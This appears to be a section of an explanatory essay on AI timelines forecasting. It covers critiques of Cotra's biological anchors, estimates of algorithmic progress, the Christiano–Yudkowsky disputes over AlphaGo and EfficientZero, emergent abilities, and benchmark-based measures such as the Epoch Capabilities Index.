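Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a fictional dialogue published in December 2021 in which he argues first with Moravec and later with a character who represents Open Philanthropy. He thinks the date of AGI depends partly on how much computing power is available, which Moravec could read off a graph. He thinks it also depends on how much people know about building minds, which is much harder to measure, and on how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge, which he thinks people know almost nothing about.

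He illustrates this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were known to be true, nobody could get a date from it without knowing the current minimum. In the threshold formula, the law gives a growth rate but no starting level.

Cotra's anchors are meant to supply the missing threshold. Yudkowsky objects that brains, evolution and engineers use computation too differently for the comparison to help. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel. A chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another. Sequential steps can always imitate parallel ones with the same total number of operations, but parallel steps often can't do the same for sequential ones, so a well-designed mind might need far fewer operations than a brain does. He also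 points out that nobody predicts AGI will arrive in the year when computers can draw 20 watts, even though a brain runs on about that much power.

He also expected new methods to arrive before AGI. He thought that if AGI came in 2040, its developers would have used a method that nobody knew how to use in 2021. If it came in 2025, they might have used a known method, but then Cotra's model would be wrong anyway. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to brain size would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3. He noted that Cotra's median matched Platt's law, a half-serious rule that people always predict AI about 30 years ahead.

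Karnofsky replied that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra hadn't made. He reads her estimate as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive, because by the time anyone can afford to train a brain-sized model by brute force, somebody will probably have built transformative AI that way or found a cheaper method. A new method would bring the date forward without contradicting the bound. Cotra had said much the same in her report.

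The evolution anchor makes most sense as an upper bound on how long AI will take. If $1,000 could buy, within a few hours, as much computation as all animal brains have ever done, it would be strange to expect AI to take centuries more. But the bound holds only if the brute-force method of rerunning evolution works, and that would also require simulating an environment for the animals, which Cotra's figure leaves out. Yudkowsky doubted that even her brain-sized networks would work. Karnofsky thought that something close to them probably would, given decades to improve the training.

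Karnofsky replied to the point about watts that he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI systems had improved steadily as they used more power, and had begun to act like insects when they used as much power as insects do. He thought this was roughly what had happened with computation. In response to Platt's law, he said that his own median was 40 years away and that other people who used Cotra's report had medians of 15 years or less. He considered Moravec's 1988 forecast impressive for its time.

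Yudkowsky's objection about new methods doesn't apply if the estimate is read as an upper bound, but this reading also makes the estimate less useful, because an upper bound in the 2050s is compatible with AGI in 2027. To get a median from it, a forecaster has to judge how much sooner a method that needs less computation might arrive and how long everything besides computation will take. Cotra and Karnofsky made those judgments mostly by intuition.

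### Birds and planes

Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, argued in early 2021 for taking the brain comparison more literally. People who doubt short timelines often say that the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient that matching its computing power won't be enough. Kokotajlo answered that the same was true of birds. Nobody in 1900 fully understood how birds flew, and no machine could repair itself or land on a branch as they do. Yet people built airplanes soon after engines could deliver enough power for their weight. The extra power made up for designs that were crude compared with a bird's.

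If AI is similar, computing power corresponds to engine power, and once developers have enough of it, they can succeed by trial and error without understanding the brain or matching its efficiency. On this view the lower anchors deserve more weight, because much of the case against them is that people can't yet match what evolution produced.

Yudkowsky used the Wright Flyer as an example of a breakthrough whose date almost nobody could predict, while Kokotajlo used early aviation to argue that one measurement gives a good idea of the date. Kokotajlo chose engine power already knowing how aviation had developed. An observer in 1890 might have thought that steering mattered more, and the Wright brothers did have to solve that problem too. The success of large language models has since made Kokotajlo's analogy more convincing, because they improved enormously with more computation while researchers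 still understood little about how they worked.

### Where the forecast went wrong

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) reviewed Cotra's forecast, drawing on a 2025 assessment by John Crox. Crox had compared the assumptions in Cotra's model, and in Davidson's 2023 successor to it, with figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Effective compute had grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, while the forecasters had assumed roughly 3.6.

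| Yearly growth | Assumed | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in the largest training runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3.) On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the difference. Cotra was close on prices and spending, even though the data-center boom had barely begun when she wrote. Most of the remaining gap in raw computation came from longer training runs, which she hadn't modeled.

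The effect on dates is large. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. A threshold of 10^35, close to the medium-horizon anchor, is 12 orders of magnitude higher. At constant growth, reaching it takes:

12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years, or 12 / log₁₀(10.7) = 11.7 years

The first figure gives a date in late 2041 and the second a date in late 2031. The same calculation for the median of each anchor gives these years:

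| Anchor | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

This is much simpler than Cotra's model, which uses wide distributions instead of single thresholds and allows growth to slow. Her figures imply growth of only about 2.5 times a year after 2025, which is one reason her median is later than the 2041 in the table. But the direction and rough size of the correction are probably right. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, which also allows AI to speed up AI research, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

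Faster growth also narrows the range of dates for the six anchors from 23 years to 12. Alexander says the anchors hardly matter, because the highest and lowest cancel out and the most plausible one lies in the middle. This is true of the average, but the choice of anchor still matters to someone who is confident in one of the extremes. By this arithmetic, AI passed the lifetime anchor around 2025 without transforming the world economy. Alexander also thinks a horizon of seconds is too short, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds.

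He judges that no new method of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. The best candidate is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. By one estimate, the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times the training computation, which is large but amounts to only about a year of growth at the recent rate. So far the evidence favors Cotra's view of how AI would advance, but Yudkowsky's view of how soon it would happen.

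Other critics had come close to identifying the actual error. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the elaborate model depended on a few lightly researched numbers, mainly the future price of computing but also algorithmic progress. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, adjusted Cotra's inputs and got a median of 2036. By then Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. Hobbhahn also thought her model was overconfident because it used fixed numbers instead of distributions for some growth rates.

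One wrong number may not fully explain Cotra's result. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that social pressure may have largely settled it in advance. If Cotra had used the right figure for algorithms, she might have changed something else until the date sounded reasonable again. This would explain the match with Platt's law without any intent to deceive. We can't rerun the process to find out, but Hobbhahn used the same framework and accepted a much earlier date. The threshold itself also hasn't been tested yet. If AGI arrives around 2031, the middle anchors will look good, though perhaps only because two errors canceled out.

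### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a newer method gets the same result with half the computation, efficiency has doubled. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet's performance. The 2019 network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation needed halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of 1.7 a year.

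Cotra then lowered this figure from 1.7 to about 1.3, because image recognition has a clear score that researchers can optimize directly. They couldn't do this for a transformative model that didn't exist, so she expected slower progress on it. Most of the error was already in the 1.7, and her adjustment increased it.

Alexander explains that matching AlexNet was an easy task and that algorithms improve faster at the frontier. This may be part of the explanation, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a later study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed for fixed performance on ImageNet halved every 9 months. The original figure may therefore have been low even for images, although the uncertainty range is 4 to 25 months. The paper also cites an estimate from 231 language models, for which the computation needed halved every 8.4 months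 between 2012 and 2023. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, close to the 3.0 in Alexander's comparison.

Newer estimates are mostly higher, but they vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several for the main phase of training, with central values from 3 to 20 times a year. Its own best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year.

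Some of the disagreement comes from scarce data. One method is to find models with similar abilities and measure how quickly the computation needed to train them falls. With few models to compare, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. At that monthly rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a median reduction of about 10 times a year from such comparisons, with individual results from 2 to 400 times, and describes the method as quite unreliable.

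The other method fits a statistical model to many systems. It gives steadier estimates but needs stronger assumptions, such as that all companies have equally good algorithms at any given time. If the companies with the most computation also have the best algorithms, the model can fail to separate the effects of the two. The researcher Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for this could greatly reduce some estimates. Developers also rarely publish how much computation they use after the main training phase, when reasoning models gain much of their ability.

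Data further complicates the definition because developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 percent of the training computation. Researchers who count only the small model's training would record a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but nobody could have made DistilBERT without first training the larger model. Such gains help competitors catch up more than they help the leading company reach AGI.

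### Gains that depend on scale

Effective compute treats better algorithms as a multiplier that is the same for every model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this is probably wrong. They started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the sources of that gain.

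First they removed improvements from a small modern model, one or several at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements each reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold reduction, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold reduction because their effects overlapped.

They then trained networks of different sizes and compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design that had dominated language processing before it. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at an easy performance target to 29 times at a harder one. An early transformer's advantage was 352 times when extrapolated to the computation of a large model in 2023. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by dividing computation better between model size and the amount of data, and this gain also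 grows with scale. The remaining changes contributed a factor of 2.6. The product of these gains is roughly 3,360, which is still a factor of 6.5 below 22,000.

On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the reconstructed gain came from the two changes that depend on scale. If this is right, much of what looked like a steady stream of new ideas came from using two old ideas on ever larger computers. At small scales, algorithms improved more slowly than hardware.

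The two factors in effective compute, the amount of computation and the efficiency of algorithms, may not be independent. In one example, the efficiency of transformers relative to LSTMs rises by 63 percent a year only because computation grows about 4.1 times a year. If computation grew only 2 times a year, the same relationship would give an efficiency gain of about 27 percent. If so, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow both factors, and a forecaster who accounted only for the slower growth in computation would predict too early a date.

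The result also depends on which older algorithm researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large models that use only part of the network for each word. The efficiency advantage of these models grows exponentially when compared with LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when compared with ordinary transformers. Cotra defined her threshold in terms of the algorithms of 2020, when transformers were already standard, so part of the progress measured since 2012 may not be relevant to her forecast.

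The study's conclusions about large models are uncertain because it tested networks with at most 29 million parameters and extended the trends by about five orders of magnitude. It also didn't test better data or the training behind reasoning models. Epoch AI points out that AI improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain if nearly all efficiency gains came from scale. Better data is a more likely cause of that improvement.

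### How fast computation is growing

Forecasters disagree much less about how fast computation is growing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites Epoch AI data showing that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Nearly all of this growth comes from hardware, which provides 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, and investment, which grows 2.5 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rate of about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. If that rate continued for five years, to 2030, developers could train models with about 3,000 times as much computation as at the start of that period.

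Whether computation grows by a factor of 3.6 or 5 a year has little effect on dates. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, covering 12 orders of magnitude takes 11.6 years at the lower rate and 10.2 years at the higher. The rate at which algorithms improve has a much larger effect. With computation growing by a factor of 4 a year, the same increase takes 13.3 years if algorithms improve by a factor of 2 a year, 7.5 years if they improve by a factor of 10, and 5.2 years if they improve by a factor of 50. Counting from 2020, these rates give dates in 2033, 2027 and 2025.

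The last of those dates has passed, so a forecaster who believes progress is 50 times a year must either raise the threshold or assume that the fast progress began recently. The 2027 date is close to the AI Futures Project's latest forecast for its Superhuman AI Researcher, though the project instead uses thresholds based on time horizons.

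## How the choice of measure decides whether progress looks sudden

Anyone who says a technology has jumped needs a unit of measurement, an earlier trend to compare it with, and some idea of how much work went into the result. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about all three in 2021, first over programs that play the board game Go and then over programs that learn video games. Depending on these choices, the same Go program could be about 5 or about 14 years ahead of trend.

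### Elo points and stones

Go players measure strength in two ways. Elo ratings, which come from chess, depend only on who beats whom. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player should win this share of games:

win probability = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, 400 points means 91 percent, and 800 points means 99 percent.

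The other measure is the stone, a free move that the stronger player gives the weaker one at the start. A difference of one amateur grade, or dan, is worth roughly one stone. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, equate an amateur dan with about 230 Elo points.

Steady progress in Elo can look sudden to people who only follow the results. Suppose a program gains 200 points a year while the human champion's rating stays the same. The program wins 1 percent of their games four years before it catches up, 9 percent two years before, and 91 percent two years after. Its rating rises at a constant rate, but most of the change in its win rate happens in the two years on either side of catching up.

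Linear growth in Elo ratings isn't obviously slow progress. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) used the steady rise of chess ratings to argue that exponential growth in computer speed and algorithms can produce less than exponential growth in performance. Some readers objected that linear growth in Elo should count as exponential growth in quality. The odds of winning do grow exponentially, since every 400 points multiplies them by ten, but Elo ratings don't measure whether a player with ten times the odds is ten times as good.

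### How far AlphaGo was ahead of trend

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself and beat the version that had defeated Lee 100–0. Yudkowsky takes this history as evidence for a discontinuous takeoff. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes the argument that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go performance even though it added only a little to existing AI technology. The advance was large when measured by playing strength but small when measured by new ideas.

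In September 2021 Christiano argued to Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump AlphaGo made, and tried to calculate its size in front of a chatroom audience. He took his trend line from *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), which predates AlphaGo. According to that report, Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and better hardware was responsible for around half of the gain.

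Christiano estimated that the best programs of 2012 played at 4 to 5 amateur dan, and that the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was 4 to 5 stones stronger. That is almost exactly on trend, even before subtracting a stone for the extra computing power. AlphaGo Zero, the best later version, gained about 8 more stones, which put it 7 to 10 stones ahead of trend. Christiano attributed about 3 of those stones to computing power and called the result 5 or 6 years ahead of schedule. (He called the program AlphaZero, the name of a successor that also plays chess, but the ratings he cited are AlphaGo Zero's.)

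He then redid the sum in Elo. He put earlier progress at about 200 points a year and AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

Only about 5 years had passed, so the program was 11 years ahead. Christiano subtracted at least 2 years for the hardware used during play, and a further amount because self-play exaggerates Elo differences at the top, which left 7 to 9 years. He later revised this to about 10, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". AI Impacts' survey of past technologies counted jumps of at least ten years as discontinuities, so only his later estimate would have qualified, and just barely.

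DeepMind's ratings show how much depends on the starting point. The AlphaGo ratings below come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, and the rating for Crazy Stone, a leading commercial program, comes from the 2016 paper. The last column converts each lead over Crazy Stone into years at 200 points a year.

| Program | Hardware during play | Elo | Years of earlier progress |
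|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, 2015 version | 32 ordinary processors | 1,929 | – |
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | 1,202 ordinary processors, 176 graphics chips | 3,144 | 6 |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | 48 of Google's AI chips | 3,739 | 9 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4 of Google's AI chips | 4,858 | 15 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 4 of Google's AI chips | 5,185 | 16 |

AlphaGo Zero's lead over the 2015 version of Crazy Stone is 3,256 points, close to Christiano's figure for its lead over the programs of 2012. If the comparison starts in 2015 instead of 2012, 16 years of progress took about 2 years, which put AlphaGo Zero 14 years ahead of trend. The later starting point makes the jump look bigger because Go programs had improved more slowly than usual just before AlphaGo.

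The conversion between stones and Elo is also uncertain. Silver and Huang's team gave other programs four handicap stones against AlphaGo, equal to three free moves under the rules they used. The programs' ratings rose by 458 to 597 points, or roughly 150 to 200 points per free move. At that rate, Christiano's 3,200 points equal 16 to 21 stones, instead of the 14 he would get at 230 points per stone. At one stone a year, the choice of conversion alone could move his estimate by up to seven years.

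The ratings are less certain at the top. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because self-play bias would otherwise make its ratings unrealistically high. Those matches tie the earlier versions to human players, but AlphaGo Zero's rating still rests on games against other programs. A player who wins nearly every game could be 1,000 or 2,000 points stronger than its opponents.

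### Choosing the measure in hindsight

Yudkowsky was suspicious when Christiano began by measuring Go progress in handicap stones. He said Elo was the obvious measure, and that someone could have adjusted the measure in hindsight until AlphaGo seemed predictable. He asked what the history of chess programs would look like in pawn handicaps. He also thought that going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years was an enormous leap, and he doubted that the earlier programs had really reached 5 dan.

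Measured in stones, that leap is ordinary. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts each professional grade as a third of a stone and treats a 9-dan professional as equal to a hypothetical 9-dan amateur. Going from 5-dan amateur to the top professional rank is then a gain of 4 stones, and doing so in four years exactly matches the old rate of one stone a year. This comparison depends on the site's stated assumption that a stone means the same thing at every level.

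Christiano replied that by "stone" he only meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph he had posted was from 2014 (the report is dated December 2013). This answers the charge of hindsight well, at least for the trend line. Switching to Elo also made AlphaGo look more surprising, so he clearly wasn't choosing the unit to help his case. But he made several other choices after he knew the result, including which program to start from and how much to subtract for hardware.

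Forecasts that people made before the 2016 match are better evidence, because nobody could adjust them afterwards. Silver and Huang's team wrote that people had thought a win against a professional was at least a decade away. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, disputed this the day before the match with Lee Sedol. According to Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, nobody had surveyed experts rigorously, and those who had given an opinion disagreed:

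- Rémi Coulom, who designed Crazy Stone, was among those who had said it would take another decade or so.
- Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, said in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away.
- Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in 2011 and expected superhuman Go in four years, which was one year too early.

Brundage made his own forecast by extending DeepMind's data on how AlphaGo's rating rose with more graphics chips to about five minutes of thinking per move. This gave a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee Sedol's level, before counting any improvement to the program. He concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of beating Lee.

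Yamashita's success shows that AlphaGo's victory was less surprising than its strength. His extrapolation got the date of superhuman Go nearly right, while the trend of 200 points a year was about a decade behind by the end of 2017. A forecaster can be right about when AI passes a threshold and still be unprepared for how far past it the next version goes. Yamashita's success doesn't show that trend lines are reliable, because it is only one forecast, and Brundage notes that he would probably have moved his date later if he had redone the calculation during the slowdown.

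Even AI's progress in Go looks gradual over a longer period. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, counts more than 30 years between the first programs that could beat human beginners and the first superhuman ones. But AI crossed the professional part of the human range in under two years, from AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui to its win over Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017. People who expected AI to pause at human level would have been reassured by the 30-year figure but alarmed by how quickly AI passed the professionals.

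### Paying for the jump

Brundage also asked how much of AlphaGo's advantage came from better methods. DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 people, while Facebook had one or two building a rival program. DeepMind also had a large collection of human games and far more hardware than any earlier Go project had reported. On the smallest setup, AlphaGo had an Elo rating of about 2,200 and was probably only slightly better than the Go program Crazy Stone. On the largest, which had 280 graphics chips, its rating was well over 3,000. In *performance trends in ai*, srconstantin (2017) interprets the same data as showing that exponential growth in hardware produced roughly linear growth in Elo.

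Much of AlphaGo's jump in October 2015 came from a rich laboratory doing at once what hobbyists might have done over several years. The part due to any breakthrough in DeepMind's methods is therefore much smaller than the whole jump.

The same adjustment works less well for AlphaGo Zero. Brundage wrote that learning without human games would be more impressive, and DeepMind then achieved this with AlphaGo Zero. The system was also over 1,400 Elo points stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, and used a twelfth as many AI chips during play. Silver and colleagues attributed about 600 points to a new type of network and about 600 more to merging two networks into one. At the old rate of about 200 points a year, the gains from those two design changes would have taken six years.

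Christiano attributed the size of the gain to how few people had been working on Go. He asked Yudkowsky to predict whether neural networks had caused a similar jump in chess, which had attracted more work. Yudkowsky guessed that computer chess had jumped a little with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion, and again with DeepMind's programs, but said he had no strong opinion. Neither settled the question, though it would have been a useful test of whether progress is smoother when more work goes into a field.

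### 100,000 frames of Atari

On November 3, 2021, Yudkowsky showed Christiano and colleagues a new result that struck him as "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view, at least for modern AI. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero, on which it was based, had used 200 million. This suggested that EfficientZero needed up to 2,000 times fewer frames, an improvement in a kind of AI that Yudkowsky thought especially relevant to AGI.

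The two figures weren't comparable, because MuZero had reached a higher score by the end of its longer training. The 200 million frames also belonged to a version of MuZero that reuses old frames. The original needed 20 billion. Depending on the comparison, EfficientZero's advantage was any of these:

| Comparison | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|
| Frames in the original MuZero's full training | 200,000 times |
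| Frames in the full training of the version that reuses them | 2,000 times |
| Score relative to humans, compared with the previous best after 100,000 frames | about 2.8 times |
| Frames needed to reach the same score (estimate) | about 4 times |

Yudkowsky rejected the comparison of scores as meaningless. He said what mattered was how many frames the older program would need to catch up, and Christiano agreed that frames were the natural unit. The pseudonymous researcher Gwern Branwen extended a line on a graph and estimated that the older program would need about 4 times as many frames.

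As a baseline, Christiano then guessed that MuZero had been about 2 times as efficient as the best program a year earlier, which had been about 4 times as efficient as the one before that. The sequence 4, 2, 4 has no obvious jump. The first two gains multiply to 8 over two years, or about 2.8 times a year, so a further fourfold gain equals about 1.3 years of progress at that rate. Even a hundredfold gain would have equaled only 4.4 years, because the field was already moving so fast.

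He also questioned the comparison with MuZero, which had never held the record for learning from so few frames. In late 2020, a smaller academic group held that record with SPR, a program that was better at predicting what would happen next in a game. Combining SPR's predictions with MuZero's search would be expected to beat both programs, and a DeepMind paper soon reported that this combination was about twice as efficient as MuZero alone. Christiano still thought EfficientZero's gain on 8 of the 27 games was large and faster than the earlier trend.

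Christiano's estimate also depended on how much effort had already gone into the problem. If DeepMind had tried equally hard to learn from few frames and failed, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10 to 20 percent chance of big progress, but he thought DeepMind probably hadn't tried. Yudkowsky replied that the last step to AGI could then also come from a neglected area of research. Christiano accepted that his view depends on this not happening, and expected anything close to transformative AI to receive far more work than language models did in 2021.

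On November 5 Holden Karnofsky asked why the argument had continued after Gwern's estimate. He had expected Yudkowsky to ask whether the sequence was 4, 2, 4 or closer to 4, 2, 100, and to withdraw his objection if it was 4, 2, 4. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his fault. He had first assumed an improvement of 10 to 100 times, and he agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was a standard speed for software.

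Three weeks later Christiano argued that he deserved credit because the effect had turned out to be smaller than Yudkowsky first believed, and because DeepMind, which seemed not to have cared much about this measure, had published similar results just after their discussion. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and told him, "you win a Bayes point". He admitted that he had rushed in with exciting news without allowing for the tendency of such news to be exaggerated.

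The concession is smaller than it sounds, partly because the fourfold figure was still a rough estimate. EfficientZero's first author told Yudkowsky that the team hadn't measured it. Yudkowsky also pointed out that most weeks are uneventful even in a world of sudden jumps, so Christiano would win a little credit most of the time and Yudkowsky would win more back every year or two.

Suppose Christiano gives any new result a 5 percent chance of being a jump and Yudkowsky gives it 15 percent. Each ordinary result favors Christiano by a factor of 0.95/0.85, or 1.12, and each jump favors Yudkowsky by a factor of 3, so it takes about ten ordinary results to cancel one jump. This comparison works only if both sides agree beforehand on which results to count and what a jump is. Otherwise Yudkowsky can select dramatic results, and Christiano can choose a baseline that makes each of them look ordinary.

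### Emergent abilities

Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that a change that looked like a 20 percent improvement might let some other technique work for the first time, and that this worried him more than the size of the efficiency gain. Researchers soon had a similar argument about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

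Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how the models were scored. If a model must produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p^10.

| Digits right | Whole answers right |
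|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A score that gives partial credit can rise steadily as models grow, while a score that gives none stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the scores rose gradually instead of jumping. They also found that over 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

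The jumps can still matter, because the all-or-nothing score may be the relevant one. A bank, for example, can't use an account number with nine of ten digits right. Partial credit helps a forecaster who knows in advance to track digit accuracy. Finding a smooth measure only after the jump, as Yudkowsky suspected Christiano of doing with Go, is too late to help the forecast.

Later work suggests that scoring is only part of the explanation. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predict text instead of by their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a certain level and then improved, even under scores that give partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that training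 smaller models directly on a task makes the ability appear earlier. In some cases this let them predict when the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Training computation is growing about fourfold a year, so this gives roughly one year's warning.

### Fixing the terms in advance

Brundage thought that breakthroughs would surprise people less if someone regularly published forecasts for different amounts of hardware, data and effort. Together with the Go and Atari disputes, this suggests a procedure for anyone who wants to use a future result as evidence about takeoff:

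1. Choose the measure, and say why it tracks the ability or impact in question.
2. Name the system to compare with, its date, and the rate of progress before it.
3. Record the hardware, data and people behind the earlier results, and forecast what would happen if a much larger project entered the field.
4. Decide how many years of progress at once will count as a jump, and give that a probability.

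In 2012, a forecaster could have predicted that Go programs would improve by 200 points a year, or about 1,000 points by 2017. The actual gain was around 3,200 points, and still about 2,800 after subtracting 400 for Christiano's 2-year hardware allowance. AlphaGo Zero would have been a surprise under nearly any terms set in advance. EfficientZero probably wouldn't have been, if the forecaster had measured progress by the number of frames needed to reach a given score.

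The third step is the hardest, because forecasters often fail to predict a sudden rise in effort. If most of a jump came from spending, researchers' ideas may still be improving as steadily as Christiano thinks. But DeepMind's spending contributed to the strength of the AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol, and a forecast of when AGI will arrive has to include spending too.

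## Benchmarks and task length as measures of progress

Results in Go and Atari show how good AI is at particular games, but forecasting AGI requires a measure that covers many kinds of work and stays useful as AI improves. Most tests of AI, called benchmarks, stop being useful too soon to show a trend. METR tried to solve this by measuring the length of tasks AI can complete, in hours of human work. Its graph is now probably the best-known indicator in the timelines debate.

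### What a test score leaves out

Benchmark scores can rise very quickly. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best systems answered about 5 percent of them correctly at the start of 2025 and about 25 percent by October.

The forecast for even this one score depends on the curve chosen. If the score kept rising by 2 points a month, it would reach 90 percent in mid-2028. But scores tend to follow an S-curve, in which the odds of a right answer grow by a constant factor each month. Here the odds rose from 1:19 (a score of 5 percent) to 1:3 (25 percent) in about ten months, a 6.3-fold increase. At that rate, the score would reach 90 percent in the spring of 2027.

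Neither date is a forecast of AGI, because nobody knows what score on the exam would correspond to being able to do a job. Language models had beaten humans on a reading comprehension test by 2018, yet Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that they were still useless for most tasks. The low starting score on Humanity's Last Exam was partly deliberate, since its makers kept questions that the best models of the time got wrong.

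Once models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, it is saturated and can't measure further improvement. Researchers then write a harder one, whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. A benchmark can also be contaminated if its questions or answers end up in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce a memorized solution instead of solving the problem. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk but makes it harder for outsiders to check their quality.

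### Many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gets around saturation by linking benchmarks that overlap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the method, gives each model a single ability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. A computer then finds the numbers that best fit all the known scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

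This is close to the Elo formula, with benchmarks in place of opponents. An old model and a new one can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as models in between took overlapping sets of tests.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with an ability of 130 should score 27 percent, and models at 140, 150, 160 and 170 should score 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent. Ability rises by 10 points each time, but the last step adds only 7 percentage points to the score. Someone who watched only this benchmark would think progress was slowing.

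The index has no natural unit and no point that marks human level. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to a doubling of the task length that AI can manage with 80 percent success. If so, a rise of 15 points a year would mean that task length doubled every four months, and a straight line on the index would represent exponential growth in task length.

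The clearest sign of acceleration comes from Anthropic's internal version of the index, which METR used in its investigation of the company. Since October 2025, this version has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

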